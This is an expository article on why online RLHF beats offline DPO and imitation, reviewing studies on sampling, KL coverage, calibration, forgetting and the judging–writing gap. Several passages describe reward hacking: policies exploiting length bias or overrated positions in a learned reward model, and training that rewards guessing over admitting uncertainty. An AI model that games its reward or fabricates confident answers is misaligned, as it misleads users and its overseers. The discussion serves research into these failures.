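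When training makes a bad answer less likely, the effect depends on which answers become more likely instead. Suppose a model gives a bad answer 50% of the time, a decent one 40% and an excellent one 10%. If training halves the bad answer's probability and keeps the ratio between the other two the same, the decent answer rises to 60% and the excellent one to 15%. The model now gives fewer bad answers, but its most common answer is only decent. Tajwar and colleagues show that in practice the most likely remaining answer can gain more than its proportional share. Negative feedback alone can therefore narrow the range of a model's answers, and it helps only if the likely replacements are good.

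The benefit also depends on how much the model's answers have to change. Tajwar and colleagues built artificial tasks in which the reward depended only on an answer's length. DPO did far better than SFT when the reward was highest for the shortest answers, which the starting model rarely gave. The two did about equally well when the reward was highest for answers of average length.

This argument can explain why preference training beats imitation, but not why online training might beat offline training, because DPO, which is offline, already learns from bad answers in a fixed dataset.

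### Correcting the mistakes the model makes now

A fixed dataset contains the mistakes of whichever models or people wrote its answers. During training, the policy may drop those mistakes and pick up others. It might learn that labellers like closing summaries and start adding them even to two-line replies. Older comparisons may include no such replies, but samples from the current policy would. Fresh samples help only if the model's mistakes change during training and the judge recognises the new ones.

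In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tested whether the reward model needs to be trained on the policy's new mistakes. They used PPO to train a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, with rewards from a model fitted to people's choices among four texts. The policy learned from its own texts in every run, but the source of the human comparisons varied. In the "offline" version, people judged only texts from the original model. In the "online" version, people kept judging new texts from the changing policy, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times during training.

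| Task | Human comparisons in each version | How often labellers preferred the model trained with fresh comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing a story in a positive tone | 5,000 | 50% |
| Continuing it with vivid description | 5,000 | 52% |
| Summarising Reddit posts | 60,000 | 64% |
| Summarising news articles | 60,000 | 65% |

Fresh comparisons made no real difference to style but helped with summaries. That fits the argument, because a model that judges cheerfulness has little new to learn as the policy changes, while a summary can go wrong in many ways. The exact figures are less reliable, since the paper's introduction gives 71% for the Reddit comparison and results varied between training runs. On Reddit posts, for example, labellers preferred the model trained on 60,000 comparisons to one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time.

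Fresh comparisons also can't correct labellers' mistakes. The online model mostly learned to copy, taking 71% of the sentences in its Reddit summaries and 98% in its news summaries straight from the source. This made the summaries more accurate. When the researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model, 26 of the online model's were accurate, compared with 8 of the SFT model's. But labellers also preferred the copied summaries to the human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit posts, and the researchers suspect that some labellers were using copying as a quick test of accuracy. Labellers slightly preferred the even simpler method of copying the first three sentences of the source.

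In ordinary RLHF, people don't keep supplying comparisons, so any benefit from fresh answers must arise with a fixed reward model. Tajwar and colleagues tested this by varying the age of the answers used for training. The policy generated between 64 and 256 answers at a time and learned from them in groups of 64, so in the largest batches the last group came from a policy three updates out of date. Fresher answers sped up learning when the shortest answers scored best, but made little difference when average-length answers did. They also led to higher rewards on a dataset of realistic instructions. In the length tasks that required a large shift, DPO on fresh answers beat both offline DPO and PPO, which suggests that fresh sampling and negative feedback each help.

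### The same answers in a different order

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared online and offline training in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They used an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of human judges and had it relabel the pairs in four public datasets. For offline training, they trained a 770-million-parameter policy on those pairs. For online training, they first fitted a preference model of the same size to the same pairs, then had the policy write new pairs for that model to label. Both methods used the same loss function.

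The researchers compared policies that had moved equally far from the SFT model, as measured by KL divergence. Online training generally gave better answers at the same distance and reached a higher peak on all four datasets. Its advantage was clearest on summaries and helpfulness. Better tuning is unlikely to explain the advantage, since the researchers tried several settings for offline training and only one for online training.

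Tang and colleagues tested whether online training did better simply because it produced a wider range of answers. They saved every pair from the online runs and used them as a fixed dataset. Training on these pairs in their original order would reproduce the online run. Shuffling them lightly did no harm, but heavier shuffling made the results worse. In random order, the pairs did little better than the original offline data, except on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where they came close to online training.

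This is good evidence that timing matters, because the answers and labels were the same and only their order differed. Better answers didn't make up for poor timing. The SFT model barely improved when the researchers trained it on pairs written by the finished online policy, although these answers were much better than its own. Datasets worked better when at least one answer in each pair came from the SFT model.

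But when the researchers replaced the loss with SFT on the better answer in each pair, shuffled pairs did about as well as online training. Timing may therefore matter most when training makes answers less likely, since discouraging an answer the model no longer gives achieves little. For larger policies, shuffled pairs also came closer to online training on two of the three tasks. The experiments all used T5 models and simulated judges, so the size of the gap may not carry over to current chatbots.

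### What a fixed dataset leaves open

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) offers a mathematical reason for the gap. DPO's loss depends only on the answers in its dataset, so it only loosely constrains how likely the model is to give any other answer.

Suppose an SFT model gives answers A and B about half the time each and answer C once in a million, and the preference data contain only A and B. If A is preferred three to one and β = 1, DPO trains the policy to give A three times as often as B. A policy that gives A 75% of the time and B 25% does this, but so does one that gives A 30%, B 10% and C 60%, so DPO's loss is the same for both. Their KL divergences from the SFT model are about 0.13 and 7.7, respectively. Online RLHF would detect this difference because it measures divergence on the policy's own answers, and most of the second policy's answers are C.

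Song and colleagues show that the guarantee for DPO depends on *global coverage*, a limit on how much more likely any policy could make an answer than the reference model does:

$$\max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C \quad \text{for every policy } \pi$$

In the example, the limit *C* would have to be at least a million, because a policy could always give the answer C. For long texts, the limit would be so large that the guarantee would be almost worthless. Online RLHF needs such a limit only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. If reward scores lie between −*R* and *R*, that divergence is at most 2*R*/β.

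The theorem proves that DPO can fail where online RLHF has a guarantee, but it doesn't show that the difference is large in practice. With *R* = 1 and β = 0.02, the permitted divergence is 100, so the limit rules out very little.

The researchers also tried a remedy called HyPO, which adds a KL penalty to DPO and measures it on the policy's own answers, without a judge scoring them. To test it, they trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts and trained the last four layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct for chat. GPT-4 judged the summaries.

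| | Before preference training | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1.4B: win rate | – | 42.2% | 46.4% |
| KL divergence from the SFT model | – | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B: win rate | – | 44.4% | 50.5% |
| KL divergence from the SFT model | – | 69.0 | 49.0 |
| Chat, Llama 3 8B: length-controlled AlpacaEval | 26.0% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Chat, Llama 3 8B: MT-Bench (out of 10) | 8.10 | 7.75 | 8.09 |

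HyPO's advantage can't come from feedback on mistakes, since nobody scored the new answers. Some of the benefit of online training must come from keeping the policy close to a model that already writes sensible answers. HyPO's summaries still did worse than PPO's in earlier work, so feedback on the new answers may also contribute.

Tang and colleagues' shuffling test doesn't necessarily contradict this account. Training on the shuffled data didn't close the gap, even though that data covered everything the online policy had written. But an offline policy can drift towards answers that appear in neither dataset, and adding more pairs may not prevent this.

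### Answering only when the model knows

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk that imitation can teach a model to make things up. His example, reported by the technology news site The Decoder, was a training question asking for the name of the Han Solo spin-off film. If the model learned about *Solo* in pretraining, imitating the correct answer teaches it to use that information. If it didn't, the same example teaches it to produce a plausible title anyway. The people who write the examples can't tell which facts a model learned in pretraining, so they can't leave out the examples that teach it to make up answers.

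Goldberg develops the argument and limits it to questions that a model has to answer from memory, which excludes summarising a supplied text or writing a story. In his account, reinforcement learning avoids the problem because the model writes its own answers. Invented facts are usually wrong and score badly, so the model eventually does better by relying on facts it has learned or declining to answer. By the same reasoning, training a small model on ChatGPT's answers should cause trouble, because the two models have learned different facts.

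The argument depends heavily on the reward. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *c*. A model with probability *p* of being right gains by answering only if

$$p - c\,(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With *c* = 3, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. With *c* = 0, it should always guess. The model also has to say "I don't know" occasionally before a reward can make that answer more common. Goldberg therefore suggests first teaching the model the phrase by SFT, then using reinforcement learning to teach it when to use the phrase.

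Ordinary RLHF doesn't have a reward like this. The gap between two answers' scores reflects how consistently people prefer one of them, not how serious the other's errors are. Schulman acknowledged this weakness and said RLHF relied on human approval, or "what's convincing, what sounds right".

A commenter on Goldberg's essay objected that InstructGPT invented facts more often after RLHF than after SFT. But that comparison used tasks that supplied the facts, and Goldberg had excluded such tasks. He would predict the large improvement with RLHF on TruthfulQA, where a model has to answer from memory. That result only weakly supports him, because a model can avoid a common misconception without admitting when it doesn't know something.

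A more direct test is to fine-tune a model on facts it doesn't know and see whether it makes things up more often. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues in which training on new information at first made the model do this less, and later made it do it more. That supports Schulman's claim that imitation can teach a model to make things up, but shows that it doesn't always do so.

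Kalai and colleagues, however, prove that pretraining alone should produce errors about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, so imitation isn't the original cause. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should be wrong on at least about 20% of birthday questions. They blame the persistence of these errors on tests that give one point for a correct answer and none for either a mistake or "I don't know". This is the case of *c* = 0, in which a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits uncertainty. Developers who use reinforcement learning to raise scores on such tests may therefore be teaching models to invent answers, as SFT can also do.

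Another difficulty is that GPT-4 became less calibrated after post-training, according to OpenAI's 2023 report on the model. A model is *calibrated* if, for example, about 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% are right. Schulman's argument might lead one to expect post-training to improve a model's awareness of what it knows.

Part of that drop in calibration could come from the training objective. Suppose a model gives option A a 70% chance of being right. Its average pretraining loss is lowest when it assigns A a probability of 70%. If training instead rewards correct answers, the model gets the most reward by always answering A, so A's probability rises towards 100%. The model may still have the information it needs to express doubt in words, but its probabilities no longer show it. The GPT-4 result is therefore evidence that post-training doesn't automatically improve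 calibration, but not evidence against using a suitable reward to teach a model when to abstain.

### Less damage to other abilities

Training on a model's own answers may also help by preserving its other abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, using either SFT or reinforcement learning, then tested it on unrelated tasks such as general knowledge, coding and following instructions. The reward depended only on whether an answer succeeded, and they used no KL penalty. Because results depend on training settings, they trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning the new task and keeping old abilities.

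Reinforcement learning improved the new skill with almost no loss elsewhere. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) could reach similar scores on the new task, but performance on old tasks fell much more, especially after training on mathematics.

The amount a model forgot depended on how far its answers to the *new* task had moved from the original model's, measured by KL divergence. This shift explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image-recognition experiment. Reinforcement learning reweights answers the model already gives, so it tends to find a solution close to the original model. SFT trains the model to match the examples, even when answers closer to its own would also solve the task.

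Shenfeld and colleagues also compared methods with and without negative examples, and found that learning from the model's own answers, rather than using negative examples, kept the changes small. SFT could do equally well with the right examples. In the image experiment, SFT on the correct labels closest to the original model's behaviour caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a model already trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's trade-off. This agrees with Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that SFT on a model's own selected answers changes few of its weights.

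These experiments used objective rewards, so they are only indirect evidence of why people might prefer an RLHF chatbot. Users ask about many subjects, so a method that improves some answers without making others worse has an advantage. But RLHF usually follows SFT, which may already have caused some forgetting. InstructGPT's developers also mixed pretraining text into reinforcement learning, so they evidently didn't rely on reinforcement learning alone to preserve the model's abilities.

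### No new information from people

Tang and colleagues themselves point out a puzzle in the strongest evidence for sampling. When a reward model trained on old comparisons scores the policy's new answers, the scores can't add any information about people's preferences beyond what was already in the comparisons or the starting model.

Information theory makes the objection precise. Let *H* be what people want, *D* the recorded comparisons and π the trained policy. If the starting model is fixed and the policy learns about *H* only through *D*, then

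$$I(H;\pi) \le I(H;D)$$

where *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Generating a million more answers doesn't change this limit. Ziegler and colleagues' online version escaped it because people judged the new answers, so its success can't explain why sampling helps when the reward model is fixed.

The limit also applies to offline training, though, and neither method necessarily comes close to it. Sampling could help a policy make better use of the same comparisons. It also shows where the policy is drifting, and HyPO used this information to improve on DPO without new labels. A reward model may also generalize better from the comparisons than a policy trained on them directly, which Swamy and colleagues have tested in controlled experiments. In Tang and colleagues' study, separate preference models judged pairs more accurately than offline policies of the same size.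 But offline policies that judged pairs more accurately didn't generally write better answers, so accuracy alone can't explain the gap.

The preference model also became less accurate during training, mislabelling more of the online policy's answers as the policy moved further from the original data. The objection is therefore most serious late in training, when the policy produces new kinds of answers and the old comparisons are least useful for predicting whether people would like them.

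## A judge may be easier to learn than an answerer

If new answers add no information about what people want, online training must make better use of the comparisons it already has. It might do this by first learning to judge answers and then learning to write them, since judging may be easier than writing (the generation-verification gap).

Andrej Karpathy (2024) gave an informal version of the argument in *RLHF is just barely RL*, a post that mostly criticizes RLHF. He compares it with the training of AlphaGo, a program that learned Go by playing games and adjusting itself to win more of them, until it beat the best human players. To train AlphaGo with RLHF, its developers would have shown people pairs of board positions, asked which they preferred, and fitted a reward model to perhaps 100,000 of these choices. Karpathy thinks this would have failed. A position that looks good may not be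 a winning one, and the program would soon have found bad positions that the reward model overrated. The reward models used for chatbots have the same weaknesses, and he is sometimes surprised that RLHF works for them at all.

His favourite explanation is that choosing is easier than writing. An average labeller will struggle to write a good poem about paperclips but can pick a good one from several candidates. SFT is limited by what labellers can write, while RLHF can learn from whatever they recognise as good. This would help explain why Stiennon's judges preferred the RLHF model's summaries to ones written by people.

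Karpathy's argument is about how easily people judge, which can differ from how easily a network learns to judge from examples. You can probably tell which of two birthday messages your sister would prefer, but a network might need a great many of your choices to learn her taste. Conversely, a network can easily compare the lengths of two long answers, which a person would find tedious.

People judge answers more easily than they write them, which makes comparisons a better source of data than demonstrations. This can explain why preference training beats SFT, but not why online training might beat DPO, since DPO learns from the same human choices. Explaining that would also require judging to be easier than answering for the network to learn.

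### Why a separate judge shouldn't help

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) try to explain why online training has an advantage. They start from the same information puzzle as Tang and colleagues, then prove that RLHF and DPO arrive at the same policy under ideal conditions.

The proof uses the formula behind DPO, which lets any policy act as a judge. With β = 1, a policy π implicitly assigns each answer the score log(π/π<sub>ref</sub>). DPO looks for the policy whose implicit scores best predict people's choices, while RLHF first looks for the reward model that best predicts those choices and then finds the optimal policy for that model.

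Let 𝓡 be the set of scoring rules that the reward model can represent, and 𝓡(Π) the set of scoring rules implied by the policies that DPO can choose from. The theorem is

$$\mathcal{R} = \mathcal{R}(\Pi) \;\Rightarrow\; \hat{\pi}_{\mathrm{RLHF}} = \hat{\pi}_{\mathrm{DPO}}$$

If the two sets are the same, both methods pick the best fit to the same data from the same candidates, so they find the same scoring rule. Reinforcement learning then just turns that rule into the policy that implies it. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B three to one, and the SFT model gives both equally often. The reward model learns a score gap of log 3, or about 1.1, and reinforcement learning makes A three times as likely as B. DPO fits the same three-to-one ratio directly.

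The theorem assumes that each stage of training finds its exact optimum and that the network can represent the best policy. It doesn't require the comparisons to cover every possible answer. This is consistent with Song and colleagues' example, in which DPO's loss couldn't rule out a policy that gives the rare answer C 60% of the time, because comparisons between A and B don't determine a reward model's score for C either. A reward model that scored C about 13.8 points above A would fit the data perfectly and lead to the same bad policy. Song and colleagues' guarantee for online training excludes such a reward model by assuming that scores stay within fixed limits.

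If online training still performs better in practice, at least one of the ideal conditions must fail, but it isn't obvious which. The reward model is usually a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs a single score, so the two methods seem to have much the same scoring rules available.

### One set of comparisons, two ways to train

Swamy and colleagues ran an experiment close to these ideal conditions. They trained Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts in at most 53 tokens. After SFT, they trained the models offline with one pass of DPO over about 93,000 human comparisons collected by Stiennon and colleagues.

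For online training, they fitted a reward model to the same comparisons, starting from the same SFT checkpoint. They had the policy write 25 summaries of each post, paired the highest- and lowest-scoring ones, and ran DPO on these pairs with the same settings. The policy learned only which summary scored higher, not by how much. This is a mild form of online training, because the policy wrote all the summaries in one batch before training began.

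GPT-4o compared the models' summaries of 600 posts with human-written summaries. The table gives the results from *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* over three training runs.

| How often GPT-4o preferred the model's summary | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO, starting from the SFT model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
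| Online DPO, starting from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online DPO beat offline DPO by about six points at both model sizes when both started from the same SFT model and trained for the same number of steps. Extra training doesn't explain the advantage. After one offline pass with the smaller model, a second offline pass added 2.5 points, while an online round added 9.6. The reward model had therefore learned something useful from the comparisons that the offline DPO policy had not.

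With 600 posts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about two points, so the gap's recurrence is stronger evidence than any single result. An earlier version of the paper reported a larger gap, of 10 to 12 points, which stayed roughly constant when the researchers trained both methods on smaller fractions of the comparisons.

### Five other explanations

Tang and colleagues concluded that fresh answers are valuable in themselves. Swamy and colleagues reject this by argument instead of experiment. They argue that fresh answers add no information, and that they aren't strictly necessary because one could in principle calculate the best policy from the reward model without sampling. The second argument is a weak reply to the claim that fresh answers help an imperfect training procedure, since the calculation would have to cover every possible summary.

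Song and colleagues argue that offline training can't keep the policy close to the reference model. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes, but say that adding a KL penalty to DPO, as HyPO does, closes only part of the gap. SimPO, an offline method with no reference model, also does well on several benchmarks. Swamy and colleagues add that both arms of their experiment used the same penalty. This last point is weak because Song and colleagues' objection was that DPO's penalty works only on the answers in its dataset, and in the online arm the policy itself generated those answers.

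Online training might also face an easier optimisation problem, with fewer poor solutions to get stuck in. Swamy and colleagues doubt this because both arms minimised the same loss. Additional examples might still make a solution easier to find, even if they are redundant. To test this, they had the policy write summaries for the posts in the SFT data as well, which nearly tripled the online training set. The win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% with the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% with the larger one. So adding more redundant examples hardly helps, but the original batch might already have provided most of the benefit.

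Another possible explanation is that reward models make better use of varied data than policies do. The human comparisons involved summaries from many different models. Swamy and colleagues tested this by replacing them with pairs written only by the SFT model and having GPT-4o choose the winners. Offline DPO then scored 56.8%, and adding an online round raised the score to 65.2%. They take this as evidence against the explanation, because the online round still helped a great deal when the data were narrow.

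The same experiment gives some support to explanations based on the model's own answers. Online DPO starting from the SFT model scored 58.8%, only two points above offline DPO, whereas the gap on the human data was more than six points. Swamy and colleagues find the smaller gap unsurprising, since both methods were now learning from the SFT model's summaries and differed mainly in who labelled them. But it suggests that part of the original gap came from training offline on other models' summaries. Some of the rise to 65.2% may also come from the second pass, since this experiment had no two-pass offline run to compare it with.

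The remaining explanation, which Swamy and colleagues attribute to Tajwar and colleagues, is that reward models handle unfamiliar answers better than policies do. Swamy and colleagues tested this by comparing three judges of the same size, trained on the same comparisons. One was an ordinary reward model, which scores the summary as a whole. Another was a policy whose score for a summary is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. The third was a DPO policy, whose score also takes the reference model into account. The table shows how well each judge predicted held-out human choices. A judge that rated every pair as even would get 0.5.

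| Likelihood of held-out choices | 1.4B | 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 0.593 | 0.610 |
| Policy as judge, no reference model | 0.567 | 0.598 |
| DPO policy as judge | 0.526 | 0.545 |

When each judge picked the best of up to 25 new summaries, the same order emerged as the number of candidates grew. Swamy and colleagues therefore don't reject this explanation, but they consider it incomplete because the reward model was already better on familiar data, which may be enough to explain why it also did better on unfamiliar answers.

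The training settings could account for some of the difference. The researchers trained the reward model with a learning rate ten times that of the other two judges. A judge that has changed less during training tends to make less confident predictions, which lowers this measure even when it picks the right summary. Picking the best of 25 depends only on the order of the scores, so those results are harder to explain this way.

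### Searching only the policies that suit a simple judge

Swamy and colleagues' own explanation is that a good judge is a simpler function than a good policy, so a network can learn it from fewer comparisons. They call one function simpler than another if, roughly, a circuit with fewer successive steps could compute it.

Sudoku illustrates the difference. Checking a finished grid takes 27 easy tests, one for each row, column and box. But someone who fills in the grid from the top left, in ink, has to have solved the puzzle before writing the first digit. A language model is in a similar position, because it writes from left to right and normally can't delete anything. To choose its next token well, it needs to know how good all the possible continuations are. With β = 1 and no reference model, the value of having written the opening *s* is

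$$Q(x,s) = \log \sum_{y \text{ beginning with } s} e^{\,r(x,y)}$$

and the ideal policy chooses each next token in proportion to exp(*Q*) for the opening that would result. A reward model only has to learn *r*, the score of a finished answer. DPO adjusts the policy's token probabilities directly, so it has to learn the equivalent of *Q* from the comparisons. Online training learns *r* from the comparisons and then uses computation to work out how to write.

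Suppose people prefer summaries that mention what the poster was asking. A reward model can learn this as a single rule about the finished text. A policy has to apply the same preference across thousands of decisions about which word to write next, and it might fit the comparisons just as well by learning odd habits that happen to separate the preferred summaries from the rejected ones in the data.

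This isn't enough to escape the theorem. If every scoring rule available to the reward model has a matching policy, then both methods have equally many candidates to choose from. Swamy and colleagues therefore add an assumption, for which they cite a range of earlier work, that neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones. Reward-model training should then end up in a small set of simple judges, 𝓡<sub>sim</sub>, and reinforcement learning should produce a policy that is optimal for one of them:

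$$\hat{\pi}_{\mathrm{RLHF}} \in \Pi(\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{sim}}) \subset \Pi$$

The researchers prove that if reinforcement learning finds the optimum, and the network can represent it, the result is the policy that best fits the comparisons among those that are optimal for a simple judge. They know of no other practical way to limit the search to those policies. DPO searches all of Π, the set of policies the network can represent, including many that fit the comparisons but aren't optimal for any simple judge.

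This would resolve the information puzzle. Although training a separate judge adds no data, it introduces the assumption that what people want is simple to state. If that is right, the same comparisons narrow down the answer much further.

### Making judging as hard as writing

If this explanation is right, online training should lose its advantage in cases where judging is no easier than writing. Swamy and colleagues tried to create such cases in two ways.

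One test made writing easier by asking for summaries of only two words. GPT-4o wrote the pairs of summaries for training, chose the winners, supplied the reference summaries and judged the results on 6,000 posts. The other test made judging harder by replacing people's preferences with ROUGE-L, which scores a summary by how many words it shares, in the same order, with a reference text that the model can't see. A perfect judge would have to know each reference text, and a model that knew the text could copy it out.

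The table shows what a round of online training added to a 1.4B policy that had already been through offline DPO.

| Task | After offline DPO | After a further online round |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries, labels from people | 49.7% | 59.3% |
| Ordinary summaries, labels from GPT-4o | 56.8% | 65.2% |
| Two-word summaries, labels from GPT-4o | 21.9% | 23.2% |
| ROUGE-L score (out of 1) | 0.354 | 0.352 |

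The advantage shrank to about one point for two-word summaries and vanished for ROUGE-L, as predicted. GPT-4o's labels can't be the reason for the two-word result, because the online round worked well with its labels on ordinary summaries. The low starting score can't be the reason either, because the online round multiplied the odds of winning by about 1.47 on ordinary summaries with human labels, but only by 1.08 on two-word summaries.

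The online round may instead have failed because the researchers sampled at a temperature of only 0.1. At that setting, a model asked 25 times for a two-word summary will presumably repeat itself a lot, so its best and worst attempts may hardly differ. The model would then have had little to learn from, regardless of how hard the summaries were to judge. Repeating the test at a higher temperature and counting the distinct summaries would help to settle this.

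The ROUGE-L result also does less to distinguish between the explanations than it seems to. There was room to improve, since a second pass of offline DPO raised the score to 0.358. But the reward model had to predict how well a summary would match a text it had never seen, so it was probably a poor judge. Under nearly every account of RLHF, training on a poor judge's scores won't help much.

Swamy and colleagues also looked for direct evidence that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. They used reward models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to pick the best of several summaries. The largest was little or no better than the smallest, whether the summaries came from the 1.4B policy or the 6.9B policy. A larger policy did improve the results. This pattern would be expected if a small network is enough to judge summaries but not to write them. Noise in the human comparisons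 could also explain it if the noise limited all three reward models equally, since more parameters wouldn't remove it.

The explanation also predicts that with unlimited comparisons, direct training should eventually find the best policy and the gap should close. In the earlier version of the paper, the gap didn't narrow as the researchers used more of the comparisons. They reply that the whole collection is probably still far too small for DPO to catch up. That may be true, but then the explanation is consistent with either a steady gap or a shrinking one, so this test provides little evidence about whether it is right.

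### How well the explanation holds up

Swamy and colleagues claim only that they failed to refute their hypothesis and found less evidence against it than against the others. The models were small, the outputs were short, and every win rate was based on GPT-4o's judgments. In the earlier version of the paper, they also scored the policies on the training objective itself, to check that the advantage of online training didn't depend on using GPT-4o as the judge. Online training still did better. They expect a larger advantage on longer tasks, such as extended conversations or work that needs planning, but they didn't test any.

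The most direct challenge, *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2026) by Noam Razin and colleagues, compares explicit reward models, which have their own scoring layer, with implicit ones such as DPO policies. Razin's slides for the paper, *Why is Your LM a Poor IM-RM?*, cite Swamy and colleagues among those who found that explicit reward models often generalise better. Razin and colleagues accept that this gap exists but disagree with Swamy and colleagues about its cause. They dispute the idea that implicit reward models do worse because they have to generate answers as well as judge them.

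A policy can learn to judge answers without learning to write good ones. Suppose the reference model gives a correct answer once in a billion attempts, and training raises this to once in a million while leaving the probability of a wrong answer at 10%. The policy's implicit score is now log 1,000, or about 6.9, for the correct answer and zero for the wrong one. It therefore judges the pair correctly, but would still almost never write the correct answer.

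Razin and colleagues use theory and experiments to support their own explanation, that implicit reward models rely more on superficial cues in an answer's particular tokens. Such a judge might rate a good summary highly when the wording is familiar but underrate the same content in different words.

That could also account for Swamy's two predictions. The particular words are nearly all there is to judge in a two-word summary, and ROUGE-L rewards matching words by definition, so attention to individual tokens should do little harm in either case. An experiment that kept the task the same and varied only the wording of the answers would better distinguish the two explanations. A separate judge has a practical role under either explanation, because under both it usually makes better use of the comparisons than a policy does.

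A simple judge can also be wrong. The reward models that Singhal and colleagues trained on WebGPT's comparisons learned to favour length far more strongly than people had. "Longer is better" is a very simple rule, and online training will search for policies that satisfy it as readily as for policies that satisfy a correct one. Learning a simple judge helps when people's reasons are simple and the judge has learned the right ones. The human advantage that Karpathy describes matters here too, because a network can't learn to recognise what labellers failed to notice.

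Two studies from 2026 make it harder to generalise from the results on summaries. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* reports attempts to improve Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, using other language models as judges. When the researchers trained a judge of the same size on the model's own responses, the judge learned to evaluate them only to a limited extent, and the model didn't improve. They conclude that the judge needs to be more capable than the model it teaches. On Reddit summaries, by contrast, a 1.4B reward model could choose well among the answers of a model almost five times its size.

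This doesn't refute Swamy and colleagues, who limit their claim to tasks where judging is simpler. But people often cite mathematics as a subject where checking is easier than solving, so the result shows how hard it is to tell in advance which tasks qualify. The gap in difficulty between judging and answering for one network is also different from a gap in ability between two networks, though researchers use similar names for both. A large judge can help a small policy simply because it learned more in pretraining and its feedback passes some of that on.

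In the same study, the researchers trained three versions of a judge based on Qwen3-32B, one on the policy's own responses and two on responses from other models. All three became more accurate on held-out examples of the kind they were trained on, but only the judge trained on the policy's own responses improved the policy. Even if judging is easier to learn than answering, a judge may need to be trained on responses from the policy it will score.

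*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found that more accurate judges did not always train better policies. It compared language models trained by SFT to write a verdict immediately with others trained by reinforcement learning to reason first. The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed tests, but policies trained against the immediate judges reached a higher peak quality in seven of eight matched comparisons. In a smaller experiment, an early version of a judge also gave more useful rewards than a later, more accurate version. Policy quality was measured with a learned reference model, so these results need confirmation from people.

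This weakens a step in Swamy and colleagues' argument. In their experiments, the judges that best predicted held-out choices were also the best at selecting new summaries, so accuracy looked like a good guide to a judge's usefulness. The 2026 results suggest that accuracy can stop being a good guide once a policy starts learning from the judge. The researchers suspect that a reasoning judge may learn arguments that support the right verdict on its training examples but become unreliable as the policy's answers change, though they didn't test this. The success of the immediate judges isn't clear support for simple judges, because a judge that writes less isn't necessarily computing a simpler function.

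## How far the learned preference signal carries

RLHF relies on a reward model to score answers that nobody has compared. If the reward model has learned what people want, and not just which of the recorded answers they chose, developers should be able to reuse it in three ways:

- On new prompts, it should rank answers as people would even if its comparisons never covered that subject or kind of request.
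- On new answers, it should keep ranking well as training changes what the policy writes, including answers the original model almost never gave.
- On other models, it should be able to score, and help train, a model whose answers were not among its comparisons.

Most training runs need at least two of these at once, so when results get worse it can be hard to tell which one failed.

### From Reddit posts to news articles

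In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, then had them summarise CNN and Daily Mail articles with no further training. Labellers rated the summaries on a seven-point scale for four aspects of quality. The RLHF models clearly beat models trained only to imitate Reddit summaries. The RLHF model with 6.7 billion parameters did almost as well as a model of the same size fine-tuned on summaries of news articles, although its summaries were only about half as long.

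This is good evidence that the policy's skill carried over, but only indirect evidence about the reward model, which did not score any news summaries during training. The accuracy of Kirk and colleagues' reward model fell only slightly on news, which is more direct evidence. Both tests changed the subject but not the task, so they cover a fairly easy case of new prompts.

### Training against somebody else's reward model

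*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test, in which a team at Amazon trained a chatbot against a public reward model and collected no new human labels. The team started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open base model with 106 billion parameters, and put it through SFT and six stages of reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding, instructions and tool use. RLHF came last. The rewards came from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which belongs to a different model family and has less than a tenth as many parameters as the policy. The team took 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset, but did not use its answers or preference labels. A penalty discouraged long answers.

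| | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts (win rate) | 83.1% | 89.1% |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing (win rate) | 38.6% | 53.0% |
| IFBench, a test of following precise instructions | 80.0% | 80.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 85.0% | 83.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 90.0% | 90.0% |

The side effects of the final run were small. The AIME score changed by about one point, which is less than one problem is worth. The gains are harder to interpret, because Arena-Hard uses another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to compare each answer with one from an early version of GPT-4. The developers also tracked the reward model's scores on the Arena-Hard prompts during training, so the test was not entirely separate from development. Even after RLHF, the model scored below the official GLM-4.5-Air chatbot's 60.3% on creative writing.

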